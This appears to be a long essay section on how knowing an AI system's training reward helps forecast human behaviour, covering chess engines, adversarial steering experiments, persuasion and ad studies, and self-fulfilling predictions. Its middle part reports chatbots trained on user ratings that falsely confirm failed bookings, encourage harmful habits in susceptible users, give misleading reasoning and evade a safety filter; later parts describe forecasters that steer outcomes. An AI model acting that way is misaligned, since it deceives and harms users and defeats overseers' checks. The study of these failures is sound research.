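Some forms of chess allow players to use engines. Garry Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer during the game, and played a match under these rules against Veselin Topalov in 1998. In 2005 two amateurs running several computers beat a field that included grandmasters to win an online tournament open to any combination of people and engines. They were good at deciding which positions to analyse and which engine to believe when the engines disagreed. The main international federation for correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move, also permits engines.

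Engines have improved enormously since 2005, which leaves people less to add. We can calculate the most that a model of the human could contribute. Suppose the human plays the engine's first choice in 95 per cent of unforced positions and otherwise picks evenly among five alternatives. A forecaster who knows only the engine's first choice and these percentages gets an average log score of

0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.01 = −0.28

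A perfect model of the human would score 0, so it could gain at most 0.28 nats per move. If the human chose a different move from the engine in a fifth of positions, the maximum gain would be 0.82 nats per move.

To gain any of this, a forecaster has to predict when the human will depart from the engine and what they will play instead. The most promising cases are positions where the engine rates two moves as nearly equal. A player who needs only a draw to win a tournament may prefer the quieter move, whereas the engine evaluates only the position. An agent with two aims, like the one in the 100-choice example, would follow the engine when the difference in value was large and the player's own preference when it was small. But the forecaster can't assume that unaided players choose evenly between moves the engine rates as equal. Regan and Haworth found that people more often played the one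 the engine listed first, even in games from the 1970s.

A player who trusts the engine's evaluations and wants a draw would make the same choices, so the informed-operator model explains them just as well. The case for treating the team as one player is stronger for groups like the amateurs of 2005. Someone who ran only one of their engines would often have predicted the wrong move, and so would someone who knew only how the amateurs played by themselves, because the team's moves depended on how the amateurs combined the engines' suggestions. Even so, a forecaster could describe this as the two people's skill.

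It is also hard to tell from chess whose goal the moves serve, because the engine and the player usually both aim to win. An experimenter could separate their goals by secretly giving players an engine that recommends strong moves but, among moves of similar value, picks those that make the game last longer. If players who wanted to finish quickly then played longer games, the engine's objective would predict something about their play that their own goals did not.

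## Advisors trained on how people respond

Developers train some AI systems on what people do next, such as whether they click, buy something or give a thumbs-up. A chess engine, by contrast, evaluates a position the same way whether or not the player follows its advice, and the fund manager's advisor is rewarded when the stock it names does well, even if the manager never buys it. Training on people's responses can produce outputs that push people towards the rewarded act, even if nobody planned it. Knowing the reward may then help a forecaster predict behaviour that people's own goals wouldn't suggest.

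Suppose a broker gives the manager a new advisor and trains it to bring about as many trades as possible. The expected reward for an output is

Σ P(d | x, y) × r(d)

where x is the situation, y is the output, d is an act the manager might take in response, and r(d) is the reward for that act. The sum runs over all the acts. Training makes outputs with a high expected reward more common.

Without advice, the manager has a 10 per cent chance of trading on a quiet Monday. The advisor could truthfully say that the utility will pay its usual dividend, which leaves the chance at 10 per cent, or that the biotech will gain 20 per cent if its drug trial succeeds, which raises the chance to 40 per cent. If the advisor gets a reward of 1 for each trade, training will favour the remark about the biotech, even if the manager doesn't want to trade more.

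A forecaster who expects a trade with probability 0.4 will then beat one who says 0.1 by an average of

0.4 ln (0.4 / 0.1) + 0.6 ln (0.6 / 0.9) = 0.31 nats

The first forecaster can infer from the reward only that trades will probably become more frequent. To predict 0.4, they also need to know how the manager responds to each remark. But someone who knows that and can read the advisor's remark will predict 0.4 without knowing what the broker rewarded.

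The broker's reward is also easier to use in a forecast than the old advisor's was, because it depends directly on the manager's trades.

### Steering choices in simple tasks

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, gave an early demonstration that a system trained in this way can steer real people. They first trained a neural network, the learner model, to predict people's choices in a task, judging its predictions by log score. They then trained a second system, the adversary, to influence the learner model's choices, because training it directly on people would have taken far too long. Finally, they had the adversary play against real people.

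They did this for three tasks, and trained two adversaries with different aims for the third.

| Task | People in the training data | People who faced the adversary | Target behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Choosing a square that the researchers had picked in advance | 70% of choices, compared with 50% if people chose both equally |
| Go/no-go | 770 | 139 | Making mistakes | 11.7 mistakes per person, compared with 9.5 when the signals came in random order |
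| Trust game, selfish adversary | 232 | 209 | Investing in ways that earn the adversary the most | The adversary earned more than a fair or random one |
| Trust game, fair adversary | 232 | 155 | Investing in ways that let both players earn the same | A smaller gap in earnings than with a selfish or random one |

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face, worth one cent, if the square they chose carried a reward. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't favour the target square by giving it more rewards. In simulations, it placed rewards on the target square when the learner model was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the model was unlikely to choose that one.

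A forecaster who knows the target square and always gives it a probability of 0.7 gains 0.082 nats per choice over guessing. The learner model's prediction of 76.4 per cent was too high, but a forecaster using it would still have gained 0.072 nats per choice.

The operator-alone model cannot do well here. The researchers made the two squares equally rewarding, so a forecaster who knows only that people want smiley faces has no reason to favour either. The informed-operator model does much better. The rewards people saw suggested that the target square was the better choice, so an observer who saw the same faces and knew that people wanted them could have predicted a preference for that square without knowing that there was an adversary.

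In the go/no-go task, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common signal, such as an orange circle, and hold back when they saw a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare signal appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary chose which trials those were but received no information about how anyone was responding. It put more of them towards the end, when people in the training data had been more likely to press by mistake.

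Attributing a goal of making mistakes to the person and the adversary together would predict behaviour on this task very badly, because people still responded correctly more than 96 per cent of the time. The person's goal of following the instructions predicts nearly all of their responses. The extra mistakes were lapses of attention, which a forecaster could predict from the order of the signals without attributing another goal.

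The trust game gave people more reason to think about the other player. In each of ten rounds, an investor received 20 units of money and could send some to a trustee. The experimenter tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. For example, if the investor sends 10 units and the trustee returns a third of the resulting 30, both finish the round with 20.

People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. The selfish adversary made high repayments at first, which encouraged people to invest, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The fair adversary also built trust early, but later repaid in proportion to what people invested.

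Investors tended to invest more after a generous repayment and less after a poor one. A forecaster who saw the repayments could therefore use the informed-operator model, but predicting the whole game in advance would require knowing both the selfish adversary's objective and how investors respond to repayments. An advisor-only model based on that objective would wrongly predict that investors hand over everything, since that gives the trustee the most to keep.

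These adversaries handed out rewards, arranged signals and returned money, so none was strictly an advisor. The experiments show that a system can learn from a model of people how to influence real people, but not how well the method would work if the system could only give advice.

### A hand-written rival

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced the task with two squares and launched a competition to find the best way of influencing people's choices. The organisers later tested the entries on 3,521 people. Some entries fixed the order of rewards in advance, while others adapted to each person's choices.

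*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that people chose the target of the team's adaptive entry 69.8 per cent of the time, more than for any other entry. The team wrote the algorithm by hand, on the theory that people like regular patterns. It gave rewards for the target at steadily lengthening intervals and broke the pattern whenever someone switched. In *Behind RaCaS*, one of the designers recalls that colleagues who tried the team's earlier, fixed schedules kept saying they had worked out the logic. The best of those schedules reached about 64 per cent.

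The organisers concluded instead, in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), that mathematical models of choice were more effective than psychological principles. According to Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math*, the best schedule used a model called CATIE, which combines several tendencies such as inertia and exploration. This seems to conflict with the hand-written algorithm's higher score, unless the organisers were comparing only fixed schedules.

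The result makes training seem less important. Dezfouli's trained adversary and the hand-written algorithm had almost the same effect, so a forecaster who knew which option was the target could have predicted people's choices about equally well in both cases. Knowing the system's aim would have helped the forecaster whether its designers had set that aim by training or by writing rules.

The competition also provides some evidence that strongly favouring one side conflicted with people's own goal of earning as much as they could. Among those who faced the hand-written algorithm, people who split their choices fairly evenly found an average of 28 rewards. Those who strongly favoured one side found 24.6, slightly fewer than the 25 expected from choosing at random. But the researchers didn't assign people to these groups, so some of the difference may come from other traits of people who explore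 more.

### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Language models can influence people in many more ways than smiley faces can. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when developers train a chatbot to earn good ratings from its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to behave safely, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to produce more responses like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated.

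They used four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different starting points:

- In therapy-style conversations, users described problems such as drinking or gambling. The chatbot learned to encourage the habit when the user would reward it for doing so.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
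- In conversations about a risky act, such as trying online bingo to relieve stress, users were undecided. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.
- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

The bookings are the clearest example of when it helps to know what the chatbot was rewarded for. Once the chatbot has falsely told someone that their flight is booked, anyone who reads the message can predict that the person will stop looking for a ticket. The informed-operator model predicts this too, because the person still wants to travel but believes they have a ticket. But someone forecasting before the chatbot answers needs to know that its training rewarded satisfied users and that users dislike hearing about errors. They could then predict that a failed booking might lead to a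 false confirmation.

Only the conversations about risky acts directly tested whether the chatbot could change what a user decided to do. Even there, users who took the risk were made to have a good experience and give better ratings afterwards, a setup the researchers admitted was unrealistic. Because the users were simulated, the researchers could run the same kinds of users with the chatbot before and after training, so any change in behaviour came from the chatbot. But the comparison doesn't show how well a real person's goals would have predicted their decision.

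### Targeting a few users

Williams and colleagues also tested what would happen if most users gave good ratings only to good advice. In one version of the therapy-style conversations, 2 per cent of users would rate the chatbot highly for encouraging a harmful habit. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background details and encourage the habit, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This earned the most reward because the two groups rated different kinds of answer highly.

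Averages can hide this kind of influence almost completely. Suppose that 10 per cent of people with a gambling problem would gamble on a given evening without the chatbot, and that its encouragement raises the figure to 50 per cent among the 2 per cent who are susceptible. The overall rate rises only from 10 to 10.8 per cent, so a forecaster who ignores the chatbot will seem to be doing well. But predicting 0.5 instead of 0.1 for the susceptible group gains 0.51 nats per person in that group, which is only 0.01 nats when averaged over everybody. Researchers who report only the average could easily conclude that the operator-alone model is good enough.

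The researchers tried two main safeguards. First, they mixed ordinary safety training data into the chatbot's training data. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the total, but it improved the chatbot's scores on some standard safety tests. Second, they used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, and it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings. But the chatbot learned instead to steer users away from booking at all, which was harder for the filter to detect.

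Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to reveal any problem. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original. Its written reasoning was also misleading, because it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. A forecaster who relied on that reasoning would have expected the chatbot to help people quit. Knowing what the chatbot was rewarded for would have made the forecaster more suspicious.

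### Simulated users and real people

Simulated users cannot show what real people would do. Williams and colleagues acknowledged that they had no experiments with real users, but argued that their results matter as long as a small minority of people would reward harmful advice. Their argument is a reasonable warning about what training can produce, but a forecaster would still need to know how many people would follow the advice, and whether they would ignore it as soon as they talked to a friend.

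In Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments, an adversary trained against Q-learning, a standard computer model of how rewards affect choices, got Q-learning to choose the target 73.4 per cent of the time. When they tested the same adversary on the learner model trained on human data, that model chose the target 58.1 per cent of the time. Most of the adversary's influence had depended on quirks of Q-learning that people don't share.

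Language models may imitate people better than Q-learning does, but the evidence is mixed. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites a finding that raw answers from language models recovered only 39 per cent of an effect measured on readers of the website Upworthy. In *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025) reported a more encouraging result. They compared simulated users with real data from four large studies on changing health behaviour, and found that language models' guesses were as useful for training as those of human raters. This shows only that the models were as good as people at guessing what other people would do.

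Williams and colleagues drew some support from an experiment with real people, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). The experimenters trained language models on human preferences, then gave people a few minutes to judge the models' answers. The training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to approve wrong answers, by 24 per cent for questions and 18 per cent for computer programs.

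That evidence is now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they fixed these bugs in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. Carroll, who had also worked on the study with simulated users, had reason to welcome the original result. In a LessWrong post of the same title, the critics said they weren't disputing the general claim that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

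If users like to hear that they are right, a chatbot can also earn good ratings by agreeing with what they already intend to do. Their own goals will then predict their behaviour well. In the donation experiment, the chatbot usually endorsed people's plans and had no clear effect on how much they gave. The experiment doesn't show why the chatbot was so agreeable, but flattery from an AI advisor isn't by itself evidence that the advisor is changing what people do.

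### Persuasion selected by a reward

The largest experiment with real people measured opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied 76,977 British adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with a chatbot told to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing their final ratings with those of people who hadn't had a persuasive conversation.

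To see what a reward could add, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion. In later conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The researchers used this predicted effect as the reward only to choose among drafts, so it did not change the model that wrote them.

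Selecting replies by predicted effect increased the persuasiveness of two open Llama models by an average of 2.3 points. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Training the Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations made no clear difference. For leading commercial models, selecting replies added only about 0.6 points. The researchers suggested that these models' drafts might be too similar for the choice to matter much.

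This experiment tests the operator-alone model much more fairly than the choice between two squares did, because it records people's original opinions and includes a control group. That model would often do well. Someone who starts at 20 on the scale and moves by 9 points is still at 29, so their original opinion correctly predicts which side they will be on. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would produce a shift of 26.5 points in people who initially disagreed, enough to bring many of them close to the middle.

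Knowing the chatbot's instructions is enough to predict the direction of the change. For the smaller Llama model, about two thirds of the effect was present before the researchers added the reward. An observer who knew about the reward could predict a somewhat larger change, but could also learn a lot by reading the conversations. The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between conditions. With the reward, the Llama models made more claims, and a slightly smaller share of them were accurate.

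This fits the informed-operator model well. People heard more apparent evidence for a position and came to agree with it a little more. Telling one model to make up information didn't make it significantly more persuasive, so people were probably responding to the amount of information and not to the falsehoods in particular. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. The study didn't measure whether anyone voted, donated or otherwise acted differently.

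### Advertisements trained on clicks

The evidence about what people do is better in advertising, where companies record it. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that helps businesses write Facebook advertisements. An advertiser enters some text, the system suggests variations, and the advertiser decides which to use. Facebook users then see the advertisement and may click on it.

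The researchers, all at Facebook's parent company Meta, collected past advertisements that differed only in their text. They used these to train a reward model to predict which text would get more clicks, then used the reward model to train a language model called AdLlama. For ten weeks in early 2024, they randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a similar model trained to imitate selected advertisements. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7 per cent higher click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click.

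That is a relative increase, so its effect on a forecast for any one person is tiny. If 3 per cent of views lead to a click with the imitation model, about 3.2 per cent do with AdLlama. If the two models are equally common, knowing which one an advertiser used improves a forecast of a click by only about 0.000017 nats per view. It would take nearly 140,000 views to gain 2.3 nats, the equivalent of odds of ten to one, so knowing the reward helps Meta predict the behaviour of a crowd much more than that of a particular person.

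The experiment also never tested the operator-alone model. It compared two language models and did not measure what each user wanted before seeing an advertisement. If someone wants a new book and AdLlama describes a bookshop more clearly, their click serves their own goal as well as the system's reward. Clicks might also have increased because the text was more tempting to people who had no use for the product, and the click-through rate alone can't distinguish the two.

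The advertisers are a second group of operators, and those with AdLlama created 18.5 per cent more ad variations, although its training rewarded only clicks by Facebook users. The researchers took this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions more. The informed-operator model explains this without attributing a desire for clicks to the advertiser and AdLlama together, because an advertiser who wants customers and thinks the new text is good would use more of it.

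A forecaster who can read an advertisement may not need to know how the system that wrote it was trained. Meta's reward model predicts which text will do better from the text alone. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* cites a similar test on pairs of tweets from the same brand. A model trained on the number of likes picked the more popular tweet 76 to 81 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 62 per cent for GPT-4o given ten examples. The text is therefore very informative, but mainly to a forecaster who has already learned how audiences respond.

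People may also value chatbots trained to suit them. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised chatbots, real users were willing to pay more for either of two fine-tuned models than for one that relied on prompting. This is good evidence that people preferred the fine-tuned models, but it doesn't show that any of them acted differently as a result.

### Telling people about the reward

A better test would tell people what the advisor's training rewarded. Suppose the manager learns that the broker trained the new advisor to increase trading. If the manager had been trading because they trusted the advisor's remarks, the same remarks should now lead to fewer trades. If the manager keeps trading just as often, trust is a less convincing explanation, and a forecaster has more reason to consider a joint goal of the manager and advisor.

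The experiment with the bank's chatbot came close to such a test, but investors didn't know which fund would earn the bank's representative a bonus. A repeat of the experiment could tell them which fund it was and show them that the other would leave them with more money. Anyone who still chose the fund that earned the bonus would be knowingly giving up money, although they might be doing so to help the bank.

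## Predictions that bring about what they predict

An advisor can shape what people do even if its training rewarded only accuracy. The fund manager's trades are too small to move share prices, so they don't affect the advisor's reward. But suppose thousands of funds subscribe to the same advisor. A small company on the list would finish second if the advisor named it, because the funds would buy its shares, and thirtieth otherwise. A large company would finish fifth whichever company the advisor named. By the formula (N − r) / (N − 1), naming the small company gives a reward of 48/49, or 0.98, and naming the large one gives 45/49, or 0.92, so training will favour naming the small company.

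The managers still want steady income, and the share will probably fall back when the buying stops. The broker in the last section rewarded its advisor for trades, but here nobody set out to change what anyone buys. Armstrong and O'Rourke thought the worst questions to ask an oracle were ones like this, where giving an unlikely answer is enough to make it likely.

### Stable and optimal predictions

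*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In one of the paper's examples, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, and so makes default more likely. A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a traffic service that predicts an empty road, which drivers then fill.

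In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible because publishing a forecast changes the outcome. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that such forecasts are possible in principle. Their result can be seen on a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side. Any unbroken line across the square from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal where the forecast equals the outcome. So if the outcome never jumps as the forecast changes, at least one forecast will come true after everyone has read it.

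Let f(p) be the probability of an event once people have read the forecast p, and let S(p, q) be the average score of the forecast p when the true probability is q. Perdomo and colleagues defined two kinds of good prediction, which in this notation are:

- A prediction p* is stable if no other p would score better on the outcomes that p* caused, so that p* gives the highest value of S(p, f(p*)). Under the log score, this means that f(p*) = p*, and the prediction comes true.
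- A prediction is optimal if it gives the highest value of S(p, f(p)), where each prediction faces the outcomes that it would itself cause.

They used a biased coin to show that the stable and optimal forecasts can differ. In one version, the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.5), where p is the forecast probability of heads, so a higher forecast makes heads more likely. The stable forecast is 0.75, and its average squared error is 0.1875. The optimal forecast is about 0.83. The coin then lands heads only about 77 per cent of the time, so the forecast is wrong, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.1833. This is because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the forecast's inaccuracy adds to it.

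A forecaster can score well by fitting its predictions to the world as it is, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by changing the world so that it is easier to predict, which they call steering.

### A forecast of a bank run

Suppose a newspaper prints an AI system's forecast of the chance that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Nervous readers withdraw, so the forecast affects the chance. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe such a case, and a formula adapted from theirs is

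f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.5)(p − 0.98)

Exactly three reports come true once people have read them.

| Report | Chance of a run afterwards | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9 = −0.325 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 ln 0.98 + 0.02 ln 0.02 = −0.098 |

All three reports are honest, and the depositors would much prefer the first. But the third scores best because it leaves the least doubt about what will happen. Training that selects for realised accuracy (accuracy about what happens after people read the report) therefore favours the report that makes a run almost certain.

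A run can happen even if no depositor wants one. Each depositor wants to keep their savings, reads that a run is almost certain, and sensibly gets to the bank before the others. The informed-operator model predicts this very well for anyone who has seen the newspaper, but it is less helpful the day before. A forecaster who knows only that the AI's reports come true, and considers the three self-fulfilling reports equally likely, would put the chance of a run at 0.53. One who also knows that training selected for realised accuracy would put it at 0.98 and gain about 0.55 nats. Together, the AI and the depositors act as if they sought predictability, though this may be a goal or just a description of how the training worked.

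The accuracy objective rewards reports that make the outcome more certain, whether that outcome is good or bad. If the self-fulfilling calm report were 0.01 instead of 0.1, it would score highest, at −0.056, and the same training would keep depositors calm. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that an honest report between two other honest reports can never score best under any scoring rule of this kind. The report of 0.5 therefore could not score best, but which of the other two scores higher depends on their values.

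*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which forecasts that are right on average are among the least accurate. An event's probability is always 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it will be right on average, but with a squared error of about 0.25, no better than guessing at a fair coin. Forecasting 0 or 1 gives an error of 0.01. The paper also proves that forecasts can always be made right on average, but the example shows that such forecasts may be of little use.

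Selecting for accuracy can also penalise a useful warning. If the AI reports a 0.9 probability of a run, the central bank responds by guaranteeing all deposits, and no run follows, the report scores ln 0.1, or −2.30. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) makes a similar point about collision alarms, which work only if drivers prevent the crashes that the alarms predict.

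### The best score can go to a false report

In the bank example, a report of about 0.994 scores slightly better than 0.98. It makes a run 98.5 per cent likely and scores −0.084. In Oesterheld and colleagues' original version, the honest reports are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The reports of 0.1 and 0.9 have equal log scores. A report of about 0.97 scores higher than both, even though the chance of a run is then only 0.94.

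Forecasters can improve their scores by exaggerating when their predictions influence the outcome. Slightly misstating a probability lowers the score very little, but if the misstatement makes the outcome more certain, the score rises in proportion to that change. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring report is almost never exactly honest unless it is 0 or 1.

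The log score is a proper scoring rule, a type of rule designed to reward honest forecasts, but it is guaranteed to do so only on the assumption that forecasts don't affect events. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that a 1956 paper on such rules stated this assumption explicitly.

The gap between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities depends on how strongly people respond to the report. With two possible outcomes, squared error as the score and a steady response, the gap is at most half the strength of the response. For example, if raising the reported chance by 10 percentage points raises the true chance by 1 point, the best-scoring report is off by at most 5 points. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly chosen responses, the average distance between the report and the true probabilities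 was 0.10, which is large enough to matter to someone deciding where to keep their savings.

A better scoring rule can partly fix this. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that can keep the best-scoring report arbitrarily close to the truth, provided there is a known limit on how strongly people respond to the prediction. But these rules are impractical because they must penalise errors near some probabilities enormously more than equal errors near others. For example, a human expert might have millions of dollars at stake when the probability is near two thirds, but only a few cents when it is near a half. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule works for every response. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proposed simpler rules that remove the incentive to manipulate in a model that includes audits.

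None of these rules would save the bank. They bring the best report close to an honest one, and 0.98 is honest.

### How training chooses among predictions

A machine built only to predict might end up bringing about what it predicts. Abram Demski described this worry informally in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), which LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* lists with other writing on the subject. Whether this would happen depends on how people train the machine. The table applies three training methods to the bank, assuming a 4 per cent chance of a run if nobody read any forecast.

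| Training method | How it settles on a report | Report in the bank example |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting to past outcomes | Matches the share of runs that followed the previous report | 0.1 or 0.98, depending on the first report |
| Reward for realised accuracy | Tries various reports and keeps those that scored best | About 0.99, if it tries high enough reports |
| Scoring only unread answers | Matches the share of runs when nobody read the report | 0.04 |

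Companies commonly collect new data, refit their models and publish the results. If the newspaper first reports a 0.4 probability of a run, runs follow 37 per cent of the time, so the next report is 0.37, then 0.34, and the reports eventually fall to 0.1. If it starts at 0.6, they rise to 0.98. Refitting can therefore end in a run, but only because of the starting report. The method does not choose between the calm outcome and the panic by comparing their scores.

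Ordinary gradient training, which makes a small correction after each outcome, behaves in much the same way. Each run moves the report up and each month without a run moves it down. At 0.1 these corrections cancel out on average, so training doesn't push the report towards 0.98.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that refitting settles on a stable prediction if the scoring is well behaved and outcomes don't respond too strongly to changes in the model. Otherwise it may never settle. The traffic service might predict an empty road one day and a jam the next, and be wrong both times. Refitting can also cause harm. Krueger and colleagues cite medical data in which asthma patients seemed to be at low risk from pneumonia because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that relied on this prediction to treat them less aggressively would put them in danger.

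Training that rewards realised accuracy is different because it compares reports by the scores that followed them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several standard reinforcement learning methods do this, and so aim for the optimal prediction and not just a stable one. But these methods have to try a report before they can learn to favour it. If training started near 0.1 and tried only small changes, it would settle at about 0.05 and find nothing better until it tried reports close to 0.9. The bank is therefore safer with a learner that tries only small changes than the scores in the first table suggest.

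People can also select for realised accuracy without meaning to. Suppose the newspaper's owner trains ten forecasting systems by refitting, runs each in a different town, and after a few years keeps the one with the best record. Some systems have settled at 0.1 and others at 0.98. No system's training favoured a run, but the owner will probably keep one that causes runs.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that stable predictions can score arbitrarily worse than optimal ones, and develops ways to find optimal predictions. Looking for them makes sense if the score measures something people want, such as fewer loan defaults, but much less sense if it measures only accuracy and the people affected want something else.

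### Scoring the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle is designed to remove the incentive to steer. Occasionally, at random, software hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. Its reward is therefore

R = I × S

where I is 1 if nobody reads the answer and 0 otherwise, and S is the score. An answer can earn something only when it has no readers to influence, so the best answer is an honest estimate of what would happen if nobody read it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms this with a diagram of what affects what. The events that follow a published answer have no path to the reward, so the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies disappears.

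An advisor trained in this way would name the large company to the thousands of funds, because the small one would finish thirtieth if they did not buy it. It would report a 4 per cent chance of a bank run. By the formula, the chance rises to about 8 per cent once people have read the report, so the reported figure is too low, but a run remains unlikely.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the error with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 with no forecast therefore made 7.8 after people read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for forecasts that nobody read, but not for forecasts that people read. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true for this company, but this kind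 of training does not steer the network towards it.

The design has other limitations. The answer has to be automatically checkable, so asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if doctors go ahead and test it when the answer is hidden. The design also requires that people not put the same question to a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first would then be predicting a world in which they had read the second one's answer. And even an oracle with no incentive to influence events can still do so through its forecasts. If a run were already 60 per cent likely without a forecast, an oracle that honestly reported 0.6 would still make it slightly more likely.

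Developers can avoid the problem more easily by training on questions that have already been settled. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, rewarded a language model for accurate forecasts on more than 2,100 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket, letting it search only for information published before a cutoff date. Its calibration improved by 30 to 40 per cent. The training used reinforcement learning with a reward for accuracy, the method that causes the run in the bank example, but the forecasts could not change outcomes that had already happened. The problem could return if the developers later rewarded forecasts that traders had read and acted on before the question was settled.

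### Simulations and real crowds

Simulations by Krueger and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether training methods differ in this way. In one, a program had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became easier to predict on the next round. Programs trained only with ordinary gradient training almost never took advantage of this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to make a worse prediction in one round to make the next round easier.

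They found something similar in a simulated news service that tried to predict which articles users would click on. The simulated users grew more interested in whatever the service showed them, and those who disliked it tended to leave. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate and also changed the users' interests more. The extra change appeared only in versions that were right more than 60 per cent of the time, so testing weaker systems may not reveal it. They also tried rotating the programs through separate copies of the task, so that a different program benefited from the easier next round. This greatly reduced the problem in the random-number task but didn't work well for the news service.

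The simulations are good evidence that the training method can matter even when the measure of success stays the same. But the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users changed, so the results are poor evidence about real people.

There is better evidence that forecasts influence real events, although much of it is anecdotal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Moore's law, which says that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular pace. Gordon Moore said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep to it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) lists self-fulfilling forecasts in financial markets among the risks of AI forecasting. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) proposed a way to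 measure how much a company can change people's behaviour through its algorithms, using existing studies of how online platforms display content. In their model, this power is greatest for a monopoly and falls when people have alternatives. A newspaper with many competitors would therefore find it harder to start a run.

But nobody chose Moore's forecast over others because it would come true, and a platform's influence on its users need not come from training that rewards accuracy. The claim that accuracy training could lead real people to act against their own goals still rests on theory and simulation. Experiments support some of the steps. People often act on AI advice, and the adversaries in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments learned to steer real people's choices when their training directly rewarded it.

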